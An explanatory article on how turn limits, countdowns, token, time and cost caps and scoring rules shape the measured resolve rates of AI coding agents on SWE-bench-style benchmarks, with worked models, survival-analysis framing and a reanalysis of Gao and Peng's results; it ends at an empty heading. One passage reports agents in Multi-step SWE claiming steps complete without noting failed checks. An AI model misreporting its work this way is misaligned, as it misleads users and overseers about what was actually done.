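# How turn limits change the measured ability of AI coding agents

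## What a turn limit is and what happens when an agent reaches it

A coding agent is a language model with tools to inspect, change and run a software project. It works in a loop in which the model reads the task and the record of everything done so far, issues one action and receives the result. A turn is one pass through this loop, consisting of one model call, its action and the result. A turn limit is the maximum number of turns an agent may take on one task before the program running it stops it.

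Developers and people who run benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) set turn limits to contain costs and to end runs that have got stuck. On a benchmark, the limit also affects the score. An agent that would have finished a task on its 60th turn may fail it under a limit of 50. The published score therefore depends on both the model and the limit, and a reader who knows only the model's name cannot separate their effects.

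### One run, turn by turn

Most of the evidence on turn limits comes from SWE-bench and its descendants, whose tasks are real problems that users once reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Suppose a user has reported that a library's date parser crashes on an empty string when it ought to return a clear error. The harness, which is the program around the model that supplies tools, prompts and limits, opens an isolated copy of the library as it stood before the developers fixed the problem. It then gives the model the text of the report, and an invented but typical run might go like this:

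1. The model searches the code for the parser's name, and the harness returns a list of files.
2. The model prints the function.
3. It writes a three-line script that passes in an empty string, and the script crashes as the user described.
4. It edits the function.
5. It runs the script again and gets the clear error. This is a self-test, a check that the agent runs for itself.
6. It runs the library's existing tests for the module. Two now fail, because another function relied on the old behaviour.
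7. It repairs that function.
8. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
9. It submits.

The resulting set of code changes is called the patch, and the whole sequence of turns is called a run, or trajectory. How an agent submits its patch depends on the harness. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) used ByteDance's TRAE Agent, in which the model calls a special tool to declare the task done. Many other studies use mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness from the team behind SWE-bench that gives the model only a command line. In mini-SWE-agent, the model submits by printing a fixed completion phrase followed by the patch, and the testing toolkit EvalScope copies this procedure.

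Grading starts only after the run has ended. The benchmark uses two kinds of tests, both hidden from the agent. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while pass-to-pass tests check that what already worked still works. The patch must pass all of them, but it need not resemble the developers' own fix. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of inference-server code, explicitly accepts any implementation that passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes.

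A nine-turn run would be short. Gao and Peng studied five leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and found median runs of 41 to 58 turns, with some tasks taking more than 175.

Papers use different names for a turn. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, count "steps", each equivalent to a turn: one model action plus the tool execution that follows. "Iteration" and "round" are also common. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, use "turn" for a whole task in a series of five, so the figure to compare with other studies is their limit on commands. The unit can also change within a single paper. *ProgramBench* (2026), which has agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, set a cap of 1,000 turns, yet the longest run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1,978. The second figure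 probably counts commands, and one model call can issue several.

### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators working with OpenAI selected the tasks from the original SWE-bench because they judged them clearly described and solvable. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need: under 15 minutes for 194 tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 261, and more than an hour for 45. Current models solve nearly all of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard as of 1 September 2026. Gao and Peng ran their turn-limit experiments with models from 2025, the best of which failed a quarter of the tasks.

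*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) is a harder successor from Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks, including some that could take a professional hours or days, drawn from 41 repositories. The public part has 731 tasks, and a reference solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. A later audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), repaired or retired 480 of the public tasks, many because the hidden tests required something that was not in the instructions. More turns do not help an agent with that problem, so faulty tasks can make a turn limit look less important than it is in older results. The best system resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised set, but scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks still range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

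Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work than fixing reported bugs, and its third version has 74 tasks. It limits runs by time, and is relevant here mainly for a design choice about what agents know of that limit.

### What the harness does when the turns run out

If the limit in the date parser example had been eight turns, the agent would have run out of turns after writing correct code in the container but before submitting it. Whether the task counted as solved would then depend on a rule the evaluator chose beforehand.

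The strictest rule is completion-only scoring, under which a run counts only if the agent submitted a correct patch in time. Zhou and colleagues apply this rule with a two-hour limit, terminating any run that exceeds it and counting the task as unresolved. For DeepSWE, another benchmark of repository-level work, Epoch AI reports that timeouts also count as failures, while errors in the model provider's service or the test infrastructure are excluded from the calculation.

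Under stopped-state scoring, the evaluator grades whatever code exists when the agent reaches the limit. Williams and colleagues do this after 350 turns or 210 minutes. For its *SWE-bench Verified* results, Epoch AI makes the model submit its current working state on the first turn after it exceeds a token cap. Ma and colleagues test the file the agent was supposed to write as it stands, and if there is no file, every test fails.

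With a limit of eight turns, the date parser run is a failure under completion-only scoring and a success under stopped-state scoring. With a limit of five, it is a failure under both rules because the code still breaks two existing tests at that point. The choice of rule therefore matters in proportion to how often agents reach the limit with working code they have not submitted. Researchers can measure this by replaying recorded runs.

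*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reports that the harness ends a run with one status if the agent submits its work and another if it exceeds a limit on turns or cost. The second status shows why the run stopped but not how good the remaining code is, so two evaluators with identical logs can report different resolve rates.

A turn limit can also be extended. In one configuration, Gao and Peng gave the agent a small number of turns and, if it used them all before finishing, a single extension with a message announcing the extra turns. Commercial tools can let the user decide whether to continue. Docker's agent software, for example, offers to continue a run that reaches its iteration cap, but permanently ends one that exceeds its budget. Zhou and colleagues instead had a larger model take over when a small one failed or ran out of time. The larger model started again from the original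 code, without the partial edits. In a simulation from recorded runs, this saved 16.4% of GPU hours without lowering the resolve rate, because the small model tended to finish early on the tasks it could solve.

### Whether the agent knows about the limit

Some harnesses tell the model how much of its budget it has used or has left. Gao and Peng added a line after every tool result giving the number of turns left. Epoch AI states the token budget in the opening prompt and the remaining tokens after each turn. Ma and colleagues instead report how many commands the agent has used. They added this line after finding that agents without it tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

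Other evaluators do not tell agents the time limit. This is the practice in Terminal-Bench, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take many hours, follows it. The *SWE-Marathon* paper lists this as a limitation, because an agent that knows whether it has two hours or ten can plan its searching, checking and tidying accordingly.

Two evaluations with the same turn limit can pose different problems if only one shows the agent how many turns remain. An agent that sees a countdown can adjust how thorough it is to the turns it has left, and reminders do change how agents behave. An agent that isn't told about the limit may follow a plan that would be sensible for a job with no deadline. If it would investigate for 90 turns before its first edit, it will fail when the evaluator stops it at 80.

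### Other caps that may stop a run first

A turn limit is rarely the only limit on a run. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulation code, limited each run to 200 turns, two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and two hours. A run ended as soon as it reached any one of these limits.

These caps restrict some models more than others. The effect of a dollar cap depends on a model's prices. When Gao and Peng ran their experiments, Claude 4 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and Claude 4 Sonnet cost $3, so the same budget covered a fifth as many input tokens with Opus. *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several repositories, caps each run at $10 as well as 300 turns. The effect of a time cap depends on how fast the evaluator's hardware serves the model, which has little to do with programming skill. Zhou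 and colleagues left the DeepSeek models out of their main results because pilot runs took too long.

The context window, the most text a model can take in during one call, is a technical limit that applies even when the evaluator sets no budget. Some set-ups also have smaller stopping rules. In Williams and colleagues' set-up, a command times out after 120 seconds, but the run continues. Ma and colleagues stop mini-SWE-agent after three malformed responses in a row.

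Records of which limit ended each run show whether the turn limit affected the results. Williams and colleagues counted 42 failures at a limit among 1,749 attempts, 27 at the turn limit and 15 at the time limit, so each had a small effect. In *ProgramBench*, 1.9% of 1,800 runs used up their six hours and only one reached the limit of 1,000 turns, so the time limit constrained those models more than the turn limit did.

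### Why long runs are expensive

The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the usual design the harness sends it the entire history again on every turn. Let the opening prompt have *p* tokens, and let each turn add *g* tokens of model output and tool results. The input on turn *k* is then *p* + (*k* − 1)*g*, and the total input over *n* turns is

*np* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For long runs, the second term dominates, and it grows with the square of *n*. The figures below are for a run with an opening prompt of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per turn.

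| Turns | Input on the last turn | Total input over the run | Part of the total that is rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53,000 | 1.43 million | 1.37 million |
| 100 | 103,000 | 5.35 million | 5.25 million |
| 250 | 253,000 | 32.1 million | 31.9 million |

A 250-turn run has five times as many turns as a 50-turn run but more than 22 times as much input. At Claude 4 Sonnet's price, the input alone would cost about $4 for the shorter run and $96 for the longer one if every token cost the full rate. A run like this would pass a $2 cap on its 34th turn, so it would never reach a 50-turn limit set alongside that cap. Without the cap, it would exceed a 200,000-token context window on turn 198 unless the harness shortened the history.

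Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. The provider stores the processed form of text from earlier calls and charges a reduced rate when the next call repeats it. If that rate were one tenth of the normal rate, the 100-turn run would cost as much as 0.63 million fresh tokens instead of 5.35 million, and the 250-turn run as much as 3.4 million instead of 32.1 million. The 250-turn run would still cost about 18 times as much as the 50-turn run, because the charge for rereading, though discounted, still grows quadratically with the number of turns.

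Epoch AI caps uncached tokens at 2 million and cached reads at 20 million. The agent in the example would need about 2,000 turns to use up the uncached tokens but would exceed the cap on cached reads on turn 198. A token budget therefore limits turns indirectly, and the number of turns it allows depends on how much text each turn adds. Epoch AI reports that models reach these caps only in odd cases, such as when an agent is stuck in a loop.

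### Limits in current use

The table gives limits from evaluations published or in force in 2026.

| Source | Tasks and harness | Turn limit | Other caps on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, November | SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 250 | 2 hours |
| *CrossSWE*, November | Changes across repositories, mini-SWE-agent | 300 | $10 |
| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, November | Simulation code, OpenHands | 200 | 2 hours, 2 million tokens |
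| Ma and colleagues, September | Code reuse, mini-SWE-agent | 120 | 2,400 seconds, $5 |
| Ma and colleagues, September | Code reuse, OpenCode | none | 2,400 seconds |
| Williams and colleagues, September | Inference-server code, mini-SWE-agent | 350 | 210 minutes |
| *ProgramBench*, May | Programs rebuilt from scratch | 1,000 | 6 hours |
| Epoch AI, rules since February | SWE-bench Verified, own harness | none stated | 2 million uncached and 20 million cached tokens |

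The same harness can have different turn limits in different experiments. *SWE-Replay* (2026) gives 250 turns as mini-SWE-agent's default, but the limits in the four mini-SWE-agent rows above range from 120 to 350. *SWE-Replay* itself gave the two Gemini models 250 turns and Devstral-Small-2, a smaller model, 128, purely to speed up the experiments. OpenHands, a larger open-source harness with tools for editing and web browsing, had 200 turns in the simulation-code study and 80 in *CodeScout* (2026). *CodeScout* also tested SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent's more full-featured predecessor, with a spending cap of $0.75 to $1 per task. Its comparison of OpenHands with SWE-agent therefore partly compares a turn limit with a spending limit.

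Leaderboards may not state the turn limit. The SWE-bench team runs all models through mini-SWE-agent with one configuration, which it identifies by release number. The description doesn't give a turn limit, so readers have to look for it in the harness's files.

Scale AI limited the runs for its original *SWE-Bench Pro* paper to 50 turns and $2 per task, according to the notes that accompany the code. Scale concluded that these limits were holding the models back and began new runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard now includes both sets of results, with grey type marking the models that had only 50 turns.

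## How a limit turns ability into a score: a simple model

Imagine that an evaluator lets an agent work on every task in a benchmark for as many turns as it likes. The agent eventually submits a correct patch on some share of the tasks, *p*. Some of these successes come after 20 turns and others after 200. Let *G*(*B*) be the share of the successes that come within *B* turns. If the evaluator instead stops every run at *B* turns, without telling the agent, and counts only submitted patches, the score is

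*S*(*B*) = *p* · *G*(*B*).

Raising the limit can never lower this score, because a higher limit can turn a failure into a success but not the reverse. A run that produces a correct patch succeeds under any limit at or above the turn on which the agent submits it, and fails under any lower limit. Because *G*(*B*) is at most 1, the score is also a lower bound on *p*. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) draw curves of the same form with tokens in place of turns, and distinguish evaluations that are close to their maximum from "budget-censored lower bounds".

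The guarantee applies when the evaluator cuts the same runs at different points. If the evaluator instead does separate runs for the 50-turn and 100-turn limits, luck can make the 100-turn score lower, especially when few tasks need more than 50 turns.

The formula also depends on the agent not knowing about the limit. Such an agent receives the same inputs as in an unlimited run until the harness stops it, so it behaves the same way up to that point. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a rule only ends a run or chooses among the patches the agent has already produced, applying it to recorded runs gives the same distribution of patches and costs as applying it live, provided the records preserve everything the rule and the grader use. One set of runs with a limit of 250 turns can therefore give the score at every smaller limit. Those runs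 can't give the score for an agent that sees a countdown, or for Gao and Peng's extension, because messages about the limit change what the agent does next.

Nobody observes *p* directly, because every experiment limits the budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared capped agents with an "uncapped" baseline that had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Of the 544 baseline runs, 136 hit that ceiling, so the baseline gives only a lower bound on *p*. The value of *p* also depends on the harness and on how many of the tasks have faulty hidden tests.

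### Two invented models

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. With no turn limit, model A would solve 80 of them: 4 within 30 turns, 4 more by turn 40, 64 at an even rate between turns 41 and 120, and the last 8 by turn 150. Model B would solve 60, all at an even rate between turns 11 and 40.

| Turn limit | *G*(*B*) for model A | Score of model A | *G*(*B*) for model B | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
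| 30 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 60 | 0.30 | 24% | 1.00 | 60% |
| 150 | 1.00 | 80% | 1.00 | 60% |

Model B leads by 36 points at a limit of 60 turns, and model A leads by 20 at 150. Between 40 and 105 turns, each extra turn raises only model A's score, but model B stays ahead until the two tie at 105.

An evaluator who ran only the 60-turn test would see a score of 24% for model A. A model that could solve only 24% of the tasks, and needed no more than 60 turns for any of those, would get the same score. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator would have to look at how the failed runs ended or run some of them for longer.

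### What the formula leaves out

The truncation loss, *p* − *S*(*B*), is the share of tasks the agent would have solved if the harness had not stopped it. At 60 turns, the loss is 56 percentage points for model A and zero for model B.

Some of the runs lost to the limit may already have been finished, like the date parser run stopped after eight turns. Recoverable work is the share of runs that the limit stops when the agent has a correct patch but has not submitted it. Suppose this happens to model A on 14 tasks at turn 60. Stopped-state scoring would then give it 38% instead of 24%. In replays of Qwen3.6-27B, Yang and colleagues found that a turn cap lowered the score by 8 to 16 points when they counted capped runs as failures, but by at most 4.3 points when they graded the current patch.

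Late damage is the share of runs in which the patch is correct at turn *B* but the agent, given more turns, would break it and submit a wrong one. Suppose this would happen on 2 of model A's 14 tasks. Then 12 of the 56 points of truncation loss are correct patches awaiting submission, and the other 44 are tasks on which the agent still had work to do. The stopped-state score of 38% equals the ceiling of 80%, minus the 44 points of unfinished work, plus the 2 points that a longer run would have lost.

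Late damage can make a stopped-state score fall as the limit rises. The score can even exceed *p*, so unlike *S*(*B*), it isn't a lower bound on *p*. How much this matters seems to depend on the model and the task. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after its own tests had passed, while Qwen3.6-27B repaired slightly more than it broke. McFadyen and colleagues report that models reached correct answers and then abandoned them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but kept them on SWE-Bench Pro.

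An agent that knows about the limit may behave differently from the start. The adaptation gain is its score when told of the limit minus its score under the same limit without being told, with the scoring rule unchanged. The gain is positive if the agent drops optional checks and submits sooner, and negative if it rushes and makes mistakes. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the results, so Nabi and colleagues included a placebo, a sentence of similar length that didn't mention the token budget. Agents told their budget did better than agents given no extra sentence, but no better than those given the placebo. The tasks were small repairs, with budgets large enough for one to four attempts. Turn limits might produce a different result, because an agent can count its remaining turns exactly but cannot reliably estimate its token use.

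Adaptation gain and recoverable work can overlap. If model A were told it had 60 turns, it might submit some of the 14 correct patches that stopped-state scoring would have counted anyway. Announcing the limit and also grading the stopped state may therefore raise the score by less than the sum of the two separate gains.

### What "understate" and "overstate" refer to

Model A's 24% understates its ceiling by 56 points. But 24% is the right figure for a user whose coding tool stops every run at 60 turns, assuming similar tasks and the same harness. For that user, the 80% measured at 150 turns would overstate performance by 56 points. Whether a limit understates or overstates ability therefore depends on whether the score is meant to represent the model's ceiling or its performance at the budget users will pay for.

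A limit that lowers every model's score by ten points understates every ceiling but keeps the models in the same order. The 60-turn limit reverses the order that models A and B have at their ceilings, because it lowers A's score by 56 points and leaves B's unchanged. Model B is still the better choice for a user who is limited to 60 turns.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can also overstate what a user will get. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An evaluator can use hidden tests to find the successful attempt, but a user who cannot tell which patch is correct and picks one at random still has only a 30% chance of getting a correct patch.

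Feedback on correctness has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 times in one run and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On *SWE-Bench Pro*, submissions after the first added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was correct. Few users have hidden tests that could provide this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as executing code or verifying a formal proof. A team with a thorough test suite may therefore get closer to the 16.0-point gain than a team without one.

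### Coding agents as anytime algorithms

The idea of plotting performance against a budget predates language models. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot beside a conveyor belt that must classify each object before it reaches the end. The robot has more time for some objects than others, and is more likely to be right the longer it analyses an image. They introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns an answer whenever it is interrupted and whose answers improve over time in a regular way. The procedure's performance profile plots the value of its answer against computing time. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, later surveyed ways of controlling systems built from several such algorithms.

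Dean and Boddy also described procedures with "one-shot improvement", whose answers have no value until a certain time and full value from then on. Under completion-only scoring, the value of a successful coding run changes in the same way. The budget curve, which plots the score against the limit, averages many of these sudden jumps, which happen at different turns. The curve can therefore rise smoothly and level off even though no single run improves gradually. Its shape reflects how run lengths vary across tasks and doesn't show partial progress within a run.

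In Dean and Boddy's analysis, one-shot procedures can do well when the available time varies little and the designer has tuned the procedure to the usual amount. By the same reasoning, an agent tuned to finish within 50 turns may score well on a benchmark with that limit but lose its advantage in a tool with a different limit.

Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent as an anytime algorithm whose answer is its current patch. This description fits stopped-state scoring, but Dean and Boddy assumed in their 1988 analysis that an answer never loses value with more time. Coding agents violate that assumption when they damage a patch late in a run.

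### Unfinished runs as censored data

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, an observation is right-censored if it ends before the event occurs. If a medical trial ends after five years and a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived longer than five years. Similarly, when a harness stops an unfinished run at turn 60, the evaluator knows only that the agent would have succeeded after turn 60 or not at all. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) set up agent evaluation this way in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*. They define the time to success as the number of interactions an agent needs to solve a task, and set it to infinity if the agent would never solve it.

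The possibility that the event never happens has a counterpart in cure models, which statisticians use when some patients will never have the event. Let *p* now be the share of patients who are not cured, and *H*(*t*) the share of those patients who have not yet had the event at time *t*. In the form given by *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), the share of all patients without the event is

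(1 − *p*) + *p* · *H*(*t*).

Subtracting this from 1 gives *p* · (1 − *H*(*t*)), the share who have had the event. With turns in place of time, this share is *p* · *G*(*B*). The "cured" patients, who never have the event, correspond to the tasks that the agent never solves.

The correspondence is useful because statisticians have worked out when such data are enough to determine *p*. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) credits Maller and Zhou with showing in 1992 that the study must last at least until the latest time at which an uncured patient could have the event. For a coding agent, the limit must be at least as long as the longest possible successful run. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that if observation ends too early, patients who would still have had the event look the same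 as cured ones, and model A's 24% is ambiguous in the same way.

Nobody knows in advance how long the longest successful run will be, so the usual check is whether the curve ends in a long plateau. Model B's curve is flat from turn 40 on, while model A's is still gaining 0.8 tasks per turn at turn 60. A plateau can be misleading, though, because a curve drawn against tokens may flatten when a turn cap or timeout is stopping the runs, as McFadyen and colleagues point out.

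#### Which tasks a limit removes

A fixed limit removes the successes that need the most turns, so the score depends mainly on tasks that need fewer. Suppose developers improve model A so that it solves 10 more tasks, each taking more than 100 turns. Its ceiling rises from 80% to 90%, but its 60-turn score stays at 24%. If the tasks that take engineers longest also tend to take agents the most turns, a low limit will hide progress on those tasks first.

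#### When censoring is informative

The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of estimating a survival curve from censored data, assumes that cases no longer under observation would have continued like those that remain. A single turn limit for every task meets this assumption because the limit doesn't depend on how a run is going. The curve is valid up to the limit and ends there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a single limit of 20 steps. The event is an agent's first claim, which ends its run, and any agent that reaches step 20 without making a claim is censored.

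Censoring is informative when the stopping point is related to how long the agent would have needed. Caps on tokens, money or time can cause this, because a difficult task may involve more reading and longer outputs, so the agent reaches the cap in fewer turns. Suppose an agent solves 25 of 100 tasks at turn 30 and another 25 at turn 60. The other 50 tasks involve so much text that a token cap stops the agent at turn 40, and it would not have solved any of them by turn 60. The Kaplan–Meier method treats these 50 runs as if they would have gone like the 25 that continued, all of which succeeded, so it gives an estimate of 100% solved by turn 60 when the true figure is 50%.

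Caps can also affect models differently. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening an agent's history, GLM often reached the time limit on SWE-bench tasks under two of the methods, while Devstral often reached the turn limit under others. If we compared their success by number of turns, each model's results would be censored in a different way. People also censor results when they end runs that look stuck, because those runs would probably have taken the longest.

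An agent that submits a wrong solution has ended the run itself, so the failure is final and shouldn't be treated as a censored observation. Counting it as unfinished would overstate how often the agent would eventually succeed. Such failures can be common. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own code through a series of steps, each a separate task. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget, and in 52% the agent reported the step complete without naming any failed check or missing requirement. These runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because the agents seldom came close to using up the one they had.

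Evaluators can avoid informative censoring by choosing at random which runs to continue. Lotan and colleagues do this and weight each error they observe by the inverse of the probability of observing it. A simpler version would work for model A. Suppose all 76 runs without a correct submission are still going at turn 60, and the evaluator continues a random 19 of them until they finish. If 14 succeed, each stands for four runs, which gives an estimated truncation loss of 56 points. The standard error is about 7 points because the sample is small, but continuing only a quarter of the runs is enough to rule out 24% being close to the model's ceiling.

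## Experiments that change the number of turns allowed

Gao and Peng ran the most complete experiment so far on turn limits for coding agents, and presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, keeping each repository's share the same as in the full set, and gave them to three models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1. Each model first did the tasks without a turn limit, then repeated them under limits set at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns it had taken. The limits therefore differed between models. The lowest was 44 turns for Claude and 19 for Gemini, which takes fewer turns and writes more in each.

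### Scores, missing patches and costs

Every agent with a limit saw a countdown after each action. The "no countdown" column gives the estimate for agents that don't see one. Because there were 100 tasks, the counts are also percentages.

| Model | Turn limit | Solved | No patch | Solved, no countdown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none | 75 | 0 | – | $585 |
| | 63.75 | 71 | 3 | 63 | $447 |
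| | 52 | 63 | 11 | 46 | $384 |
| | 44 | 60 | 16 | 24 | $313 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 63 | 0 | – | $408 |
| | 44.5 | 65 | 4 | 54 | $129 |
| | 28.5 | 52 | 24 | 39 | $82 |
| | 19 | 26 | 63 | 20 | $51 |
| GPT 4.1 | none | 62 | 0 | – | $322 |
| | 66.25 | 57 | 3 | 54 | $198 |
| | 49.5 | 57 | 10 | 40 | $163 |
| | 38.75 | 49 | 26 | 24 | $120 |

Gao and Peng report the changes as relative percentages, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. The 20% fall they report for Claude at 44 turns is a drop from 75% to 60%, or 15 points. The 58.73% fall for Gemini at 19 turns is a drop of 37 points.

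Most of the loss under tight limits comes from runs that end with no patch. There is no sign that the agents submitted worse patches when they had fewer turns. Of the patches that Claude submitted, 71% were correct at 44 turns and 75% with no limit. For Gemini, 70% were correct at 19 turns and 63% with no limit, and for GPT 4.1 the shares were 66% and 62%. These results don't rule out harm from haste, because the tasks that an agent finishes quickly are probably the easier ones.

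*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on all 500 tasks. Of the patches the benchmark could grade, 55–60% were correct with a limit of 50 turns, 57–60% with 100, and an average of about 59% with 200.

The savings are large partly because Gao and Peng turned prompt caching off, so every token the model reread cost the full rate. A limit of 44.5 turns cut Gemini's total turns by 28% and its input tokens by 65%. That is about 139,000 input tokens per turn saved, compared with an average of 30,000 per turn in the runs with the limit. Google also charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, which made Gemini's longest runs even more expensive.

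A limit can also change which model costs the least per solved task. With no limit, GPT 4.1 cost $5.19, Gemini $6.47 and Claude $7.80. At the 75th-percentile limits, Gemini cost $1.99, GPT 4.1 $3.48 and Claude $6.30.

### What the countdown changed

To score agents under a limit without a countdown, Gao and Peng reused the unlimited runs instead of running new ones, and counted every run that lasted longer than the limit as a failure. This method is sound for an agent that doesn't know about the limit, and it gives the silent score *S*(*B*) from the previous section. At 44 turns, Claude's silent score is 24%, compared with 60% when it saw the countdown.

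The difference, called the adaptation gain in the previous section, is positive in all nine comparisons. From the tightest limit to the loosest, it is 36, 17 and 8 points for Claude, 25, 17 and 3 for GPT 4.1, and 6, 13 and 11 for Gemini. Gemini's small gain at 19 turns suggests that a countdown helps little when the agent has too few turns to do the work.

Claude's results at 44 turns show that the gain comes from finishing more runs within the limit. Without the countdown, it finished only 27 of its 100 runs within 44 turns. With the countdown, it produced a patch on 84 tasks, 57 more than without it, and solved 36 more, a success rate of 63% on the additional patches. With no turn limit, Claude solved 70% of the tasks on which it went past 44 turns. So on many tasks it could evidently skip much of its usual work and still be right.

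The 36-point gain depends on how one scores an agent that the harness stops. Gao and Peng assume that the agent leaves an empty patch, although the repository may already contain a working fix. Grading the code in the repository would raise the 24% and shrink the gain.

Gao and Peng allowed up to three attempts at a task, stopping at the first patch, but the published turn counts suggest that agents did not start again after running out of turns, unless those counts leave out failed attempts. If agents had started again, retries could explain much of the gain, because the computed figures come from the unlimited runs, in which every task ended with a patch. An agent that finishes within 44 turns 27% of the time would finish at least one of three independent attempts 61% of the time, even without a countdown. With a 19-turn limit, Gemini left 63 tasks without a patch. Three full attempts at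 each of those would have taken 3,591 turns, but the published total for all 100 tasks is 1,749.

Unlike Gao and Peng, Nabi and colleagues, whose placebo experiment the previous section described, found no gain from a countdown. Agents solved 58.0% of the runs when shown their remaining token budget at every turn, and 58.7% when shown a neutral line about an attempt log instead. The way agents submit their work may explain the difference. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, the model answers each turn with a complete program and the harness tests it immediately, so the agent never has to decide when to submit. That decision seems to account for most of the gain in Gao and Peng's experiment.

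The placebo result is still a reason to be cautious about the small gains. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt raised the score by 7.2 points, and Gao and Peng had no such control. GPT 4.1's gain of 3 points at 66 turns could come from adding any text, or from chance, but an effect of 36 points is too large for either explanation.

Newer models still have the problem that a countdown addresses. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3 with mini-SWE-agent and a limit of 120 commands for each of the five requirements in a task. They showed agents the counter of used commands described in the first section, because agents without it tended to explore until the budget ran out. They also warned agents that a missing file would score zero, however much the agent had learned about the repository. They give no scores for agents without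 the counter, so their account supports the direction of Gao and Peng's result but not its size.

Evaluators now tell agents about their turn budget in several ways. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds a line each time the agent has used another tenth of its model calls. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a second model reviews the agent's work and gives it advice. After turn 100 of 150, this reviewer is instructed to recommend submission if the agent has made relevant changes or is repeating itself without making progress.

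*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a fuller message. Before every action, the prompt gives the maximum number of turns, the number used and the number left. The maximum on Terminal-Bench is 50. The same message appears during training, and this practice may help the model benefit more from a countdown than a model that first sees one in the test.

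### Gemini overtakes Claude at 44 turns

Claude's 25th percentile is 44 turns and Gemini's 75th is 44.5, so Gao and Peng's results can be used to compare the two models under nearly the same limit, a comparison they don't make.

| Condition | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 63% | Claude by 12 |
| About 44 turns, countdown | 60% | 65% | Gemini by 5 |
| About 44 turns, no countdown | 24% | 54% | Gemini by 30 |

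The invented models A and B in the previous section illustrated this reversal. A limit of 44 turns keeps 32% of Claude's successes and 86% of Gemini's. At that limit without a countdown, Claude drops from first of the three models to last, or at best ties with GPT 4.1. GPT 4.1 had already solved 24 tasks within 39 turns, and its score without a countdown can't fall as the limit rises, so it solves at least 24 within 44.

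If we treat the scores as separate samples of 100 tasks, the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 6.5 to 7 points, so a gap of about 13 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Gemini's 30-point lead is well above that threshold.

Claude's 12-point lead with no limit falls just short of statistical significance. Because the models attempted the same tasks, a paired test, which looks only at the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't, could be more sensitive. The lead would be significant on such a test if Claude alone solved at most 21 tasks and Gemini alone at most 9. We can't tell from the totals whether they did.

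Gemini's 5-point lead with a countdown is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Even in the case most favourable to Gemini, where it solved all 60 tasks that Claude solved and five more, an exact paired test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. So a silent limit of 44 turns puts Gemini ahead of Claude, but with a countdown the evidence shows only that Claude's probable lead disappears.

The models also did different amounts of work per turn. In the unlimited runs, Gemini generated an average of 1,104 tokens per turn, including reasoning that users cannot switch off, while Claude generated 316 and GPT 4.1 generated 84. A turn limit favours a model that does more reasoning per turn, but a limit on output tokens would restrict that model the most.

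### Can a limit improve a model?

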